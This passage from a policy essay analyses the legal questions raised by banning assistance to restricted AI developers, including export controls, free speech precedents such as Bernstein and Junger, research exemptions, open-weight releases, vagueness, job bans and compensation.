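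The risk of punishment also depends on every stage of a case. If the authorities detect 20% of illegal sales and punish half of the sellers they detect, $p$ is only 10%. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Smugglers of AI chips may be more calculating than burglars, but the maximum sentence in export law is already 20 years, so extra money would probably do more good if it paid for investigators than for longer sentences.

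### Refusing lawful customers

Strong penalties can also make firms too careful. Suppose a cloud firm earns $20,000 a year from a small foreign customer and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer will cause a $300 million penalty. The expected penalty is $30,000, so the firm should turn the customer away, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 such customers are innocent.

Banks have behaved in much this way, a practice regulators call de-risking. In a 2018 report the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risks. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had problems with banks, most often delayed transfers. In 2015 a Californian bank that handled a large share of the money Somali Americans sent home closed the accounts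 of the companies that transferred it, although many families in Somalia depended on that money.

It isn't always clear that the rules were to blame. Banks also drop customers because they bring in little profit, and some of the accounts that border banks closed probably belonged to criminals. But a bank gains very little from carefully investigating a small customer when it can simply refuse them.

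Cloud firms would have the same incentive. This would probably hurt foreign students, small research groups and start-ups with Chinese owners, most of whom couldn't afford a restricted training run. It matters to supporters of a ban as well as critics, because customers rejected by careful firms may go to less careful ones that don't file reports.

A minimum size would protect most legitimate customers. The November 2026 rule's limit, about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips, is far more than a student needs. For larger customers, a safe harbour would give firms less reason to refuse. The regulator could also let a rejected customer apply for a certificate that any cloud firm could rely on, so that one careful investigation would spare the customer repeated refusals.

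## Where do such duties conflict with free speech, research and work?

A duty not to assist conflicts with free speech when the help consists of words. The law gives some protection to papers, lectures and code, even when they help a laboratory, but nobody has a constitutional right to sell that laboratory 1,500 chips. The protection usually gets weaker as the helper works more closely with the developer. A researcher who publishes a method for anyone to read has a much stronger claim to protection than one who adapts the method to a restricted developer's machines.

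### Is code speech?

Two American professors tested this in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software almost like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, a paper describing it and instructions in English. Later rules counted posting such software online as an export.

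In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express scientific ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. It held that requiring a licence first was a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, to which American courts are especially hostile. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review their final decision.

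The panel said that a licensing system for speech needs three safeguards:

- Any restraint before a decision must be brief, with a fixed time limit.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The government must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove its case there.

An AI law that required licences for research papers would need the same safeguards. BIS would be a poor choice to run it, because most of its decisions are still exempt from ordinary judicial review.

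The Bernstein opinion is no longer precedent, however. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but said the same chapter might need a licence in electronic form. He also worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

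In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when deciding whether a restriction is valid. Under the test it described, intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm it wants to prevent is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules at issue passed. A government that restricted training code therefore couldn't argue that code falls outside the First Amendment, but it might still win with good evidence on both points.

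### Advice for a particular group

In the leading case on advice, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for listed terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. The Court ruled against them 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

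The Supreme Court majority distinguished between helping the group and agreeing with it in public. The plaintiffs could say and write whatever they liked about the Kurdish cause, and lobby the United Nations for it, as long as they acted independently. Advocacy in coordination with the group or under its direction was forbidden because it would be a service to the group. The Court refused to say how much coordination was too much, since the plaintiffs had described their plans only in general terms.

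A legislature could use the same distinction for AI, but the ruling might not cover help given to an ordinary company. The Court deferred to the government's view that any support for a terrorist group helps its violence, and it said it was not suggesting that Congress could impose the same ban for domestic organisations. A commercial laboratory in Switzerland is much less threatening than a listed terrorist group, and a ban on helping one in California would raise the question the Court left open about domestic organisations.

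### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine said the information was already public. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped them from publishing the technical parts (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a bomb also needs a large industry and skilled scientists. He then weighed what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that. Wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

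Supporters of an AI ban could use this argument almost unchanged. An article on training methods could save a laboratory time, even though it wouldn't give anyone a superintelligence without thousands of chips. The argument's weakness is that it includes little about probability. If a terrible worst case is enough, a judge could censor research on almost any powerful technology.

The case settled very little, because Warren's order was only preliminary and no appeals court decided whether he was right. The government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Warren's order also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, and no similar American statute covers AI.

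### Published research and informational materials

Existing law avoids most of these disputes by exempting publications. American export controls generally don't apply to information that anyone can get and freely share, such as a journal article, an open conference talk or a public website. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

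A researcher can lose the second exemption by agreeing to keep the work secret. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on drone technology for the US Air Force under a contract that restricted foreign access. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with the data, and in 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. The exemption also covers only knowledge, so a professor who could freely publish a training method might still need a licence to send a Chinese colleague the chips to try it on.

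European law has similar exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but they can be narrower than scientists expect. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before publishing an experiment that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one, partly because the work had a practical aim, as much AI research does. An appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 without settling what counts as basic research.

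Since 1988 Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to block trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and, since 1994, electronic works. The Treasury interprets this exemption as covering only existing works, not services that substantially change them. In 2003 it told an American engineering association that editing papers by Iranian authors could require a licence. Publishers sued, and in 2004 the Treasury issued a general licence for ordinary publishing work.

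None of these exemptions would automatically apply to a new offence of assisting restricted AI development. The legislature would have to write one.

### Virgil Griffith's talk in North Korea

A ban on services can cover giving a talk. In April 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American programmer at the Ethereum Foundation, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang after the State Department had refused him permission to go. His lawyers said he had given only general information that anyone could find online. But sanctions on North Korea ban nearly all services to the country, and the ban applies whether or not the information is secret or related to weapons.

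Prosecutors alleged that the organisers had approved Griffith's topics and wanted him to stress how cryptocurrency could help with money laundering and evading sanctions. He also answered audience questions, and afterwards made plans to move cryptocurrency between North and South Korea. These details made the talk look more like consulting for a sanctioned government than like publishing. In January 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case under the exemption for informational materials. Griffith pleaded guilty that September to conspiring to violate sanctions law, and later received 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

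Because he pleaded guilty, no jury or appeals court decided whether the talk alone would have been a crime. The case is still a good warning for an AI researcher invited by a sanctioned laboratory to give a private seminar, even if every slide comes from a published paper.

### What could the academic do?

Suppose the treaty state in the invented case is the United States, and Congress bans knowingly providing services to the laboratory. The academic, who has a new method for distributed training, could do any of the following:

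| What the academic does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Publishes the paper for everyone | Legal |
| Posts the training code for everyone | Legal, unless Congress also restricts such code and has strong evidence of harm |
| Teaches the method in a university course that one of the laboratory's engineers attends | Probably legal if the course is open and general |
| Answers the laboratory's questions about its own machines | Probably illegal |
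| Fixes the laboratory's software for a fee | Illegal |

The third row, on the academic who teaches distributed training, is the least certain. The terrorism law treats teaching a "specific skill" as training, and distributed training of AI models is certainly a specific skill. A court would probably ask whether the academic was serving the laboratory or teaching whoever enrolled.

If Congress also banned research on distributed training itself, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, the first two rows would change. Congress could probably defend a limit on large experiments, because running thousands of chips is conduct that a government can regulate for safety. A ban on describing the results would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict speech based on its content.

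ControlAI's British draft has no exemption for publication or basic research. Under clause 7, it is no defence to intentional development that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes, and after a conviction the court would have to order forfeiture of relevant research records as well as hardware. Parliament could reasonably refuse a defence that any laboratory could claim by calling its product research, but it should still specify in the bill that publishing a general method is not facilitation.

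### Is releasing open weights assistance?

A developer releases open weights when it lets anyone download a model's weights. A restricted developer could then improve the model without repeating most of the computation used to train it. The 150-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier took about $1.35 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 300 gigabytes, which could be downloaded in 40 minutes at one gigabit per second.

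Weights are probably less protected than source code. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that people write source code for other people to read. Nobody writes or reads a model's billions of weights that way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that the First Amendment protects only people who know what they are saying when they say it. Their article is about the output of algorithms, but the argument would also weaken a developer's claim to be speaking through weights whose output the developer can't predict.

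Scientists study model weights directly to find out how models work, and they share weights to check one another's results. A court that followed *Junger* might accept that sharing weights is an exchange of ideas and then ask the government for evidence of harm. The government would have better evidence for a model that could help build a biological weapon than for one that had merely crossed a compute threshold.

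A general duty not to assist fits open weights badly, because the developer gives them to everyone and may have no particular recipient in mind. Under a knowledge standard, the developer would usually escape liability. A clearer rule would require a licence to release any model above a set threshold, with the three safeguards from *Bernstein*. Such a rule could not undo earlier releases, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are already public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's treaty, lists them at about four and five times the proposed limit of $10^{24}$ operations.

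### Would a researcher know what is illegal?

American law requires a criminal statute to give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court rejected a claim that words like "training" and "expert advice" were too vague. Congress had defined them, the offence required knowledge, and the plaintiffs' plans clearly fell within the definitions. The Court contrasted these terms with words like "annoying" and "indecent", which had made earlier laws depend on personal judgement.

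A ban on "research that advances towards superintelligence" would be at serious risk of failing this test, because experts disagree about which research advances towards it. A law that listed specific techniques or limited the computing power used per experiment would be much safer.

In Britain and most of the rest of Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights imposes similar requirements. Article 7 forbids punishing people unless the law made it reasonably foreseeable that their conduct was an offence. The European Court of Human Rights is fairly tolerant of unclear business rules, since companies can take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it found no violation of Article 7 in the conviction of a supermarket manager who had sold products such as vitamin C, even though French courts disagreed about whether they were medicines. Under that ruling, a cloud firm would have little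 chance of successfully challenging a ban on assisting AI development as too vague, though a doctoral student might have a better one.

The ControlAI draft would ban automating AI research, including enabling AI systems to choose research hypotheses or test other systems without human approval at each important stage. A student who let a language model plan and run a series of small experiments overnight might be covered, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. The draft requires the work to be automated "to a substantial extent", but it should also set a minimum size for the project.

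Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to share information "regardless of frontiers". A state can restrict this right for reasons such as national security, but the restriction must have a clear legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. Irish courts had forbidden two clinics to tell pregnant women where to get a legal abortion in Britain. In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated Article 10, partly because the ban was absolute and the information was easy to find elsewhere.

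A researcher who explained a published method to a laboratory abroad could make the same argument. A government would answer that a superintelligence could harm people at home, while those abortions were lawful medical treatment abroad. The government would be much more likely to win if its ban covered only tailored advice. Even if it lost, a British court could only declare the Act of Parliament incompatible with the convention, not strike it down, and Parliament would decide what to do.

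### The case for restricting research

The best reason to restrict research is that better methods weaken any compute threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues for three years, a run at MIRI's limit will be worth as much as a run today of

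$$10^{24} \times 2^{36/8} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is more than the illegal run in the invented case. If research restrictions doubled the halving time to 16 months, the figure would be only about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$.

A government could instead leave research unrestricted and lower the limit. To hold performance constant for three years, it would have to cut the limit to about $4.4 \times 10^{22}$, which 13 of the B200 chips in the invented case could reach in 60 days. The law would then apply to most university computing centres as well as a few giant laboratories. Supporters can therefore argue that restricting a small field of research would leave everyone else with more freedom.

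This argument is strong if the restrictions work, but it isn't clear that they would. Much of the progress happens inside companies that don't publish it, and some comes from better data. A publication ban could also leave the richest companies doing the same research in secret, where outside scientists couldn't spot a dangerous result. Supporters reply that they would restrict the research as well as its publication, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This is more consistent, but it means investigating what scientists are thinking about as well as what they are building.

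### The case against

Critics mainly object that officials are bad at judging which knowledge is dangerous. In the 1990s, the government told the courts that encryption would help terrorists and foreign armies. That was true, but encryption also made online banking and private messages possible. The Ninth Circuit panel warned that a government trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas strikes "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". Research on making AI training cheaper could similarly help hospitals and poor countries as well as a restricted laboratory.

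The power to decide which research may continue is also easy to abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism and give up some benefits of AI, but they prefer both to a race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or controllable will make the opposite choice.

Supporters answer that encryption never threatened to kill everyone, so the two mistakes aren't comparable. This reply is convincing if they are right about the danger. But a court following *Junger* would want evidence that the danger is real, and experts still disagree about how large it is.

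The most defensible law would require a license for very large experiments, ban services to restricted developers and not restrict general publications. It would still allow papers that make training more efficient. A government that found this unacceptable could ask a court to block a particular paper, but it should have to prove its case each time.

### Bans on jobs

A duty not to assist can also put people out of work. Training large models may be the only way the engineer in the invented case can earn a living, and the law would forbid the best-paid jobs in that field.

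American courts give governments wide freedom to regulate occupations, so a ban on working for a restricted foreign developer would probably survive a court challenge. A rough precedent is the case of three former American intelligence and military personnel who helped a company in the United Arab Emirates break into computers. They had no licence to provide defence services, and in 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution.

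European law is less permissive of work bans. Lithuania banned former KGB officers from many private jobs for ten years, including some in banking and communications. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the ban was disproportionate because it badly affected the officers' private lives and had little to do with protecting the state. An AI ban would be easier to defend if it covered only technical work for unlicensed developers and left engineers free to do other work.

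#### Nationality discrimination

Rules that depend on nationality encourage employers to avoid foreigners. Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An employer might find it simpler to hire only citizens, but US law generally forbids that. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export control checks had discriminated against some immigrants with permission to work.

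Enforcement can frighten innocent people as well. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which investigated many scientists with Chinese connections. In a survey published in 2023, 72% of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents weren't a random sample, so the true shares may be lower. But a ban would defeat its purpose if it drove AI researchers to a country outside the treaty.

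Legislators would do better to base the duty on what someone does and for whom, and to use nationality only to decide whether the state has jurisdiction over work abroad. Employers would then check the project instead of the employee's nationality.

#### Paying people to stop

Governments usually don't have to compensate people when a new law ends their business. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewer nothing after prohibition made his brewery almost worthless. The same reasoning would apply even more clearly to an engineer's lost salary.

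It could still be sensible for the government to pay specialists who lose their work to a ban. If there were 5,000 of them, giving each $300,000 for a year would cost $1.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing in 2026. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was already doing something similar, paying some British staff not to join competitors for up to a year.

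Some evidence also suggests that payments can stop specialists from helping the wrong people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so, though this may be partly because the grants went to people who were already friendlier to the West. AI engineers also have far better job offers than Russian physicists had in the 1990s, so payments to them would have to be much larger.
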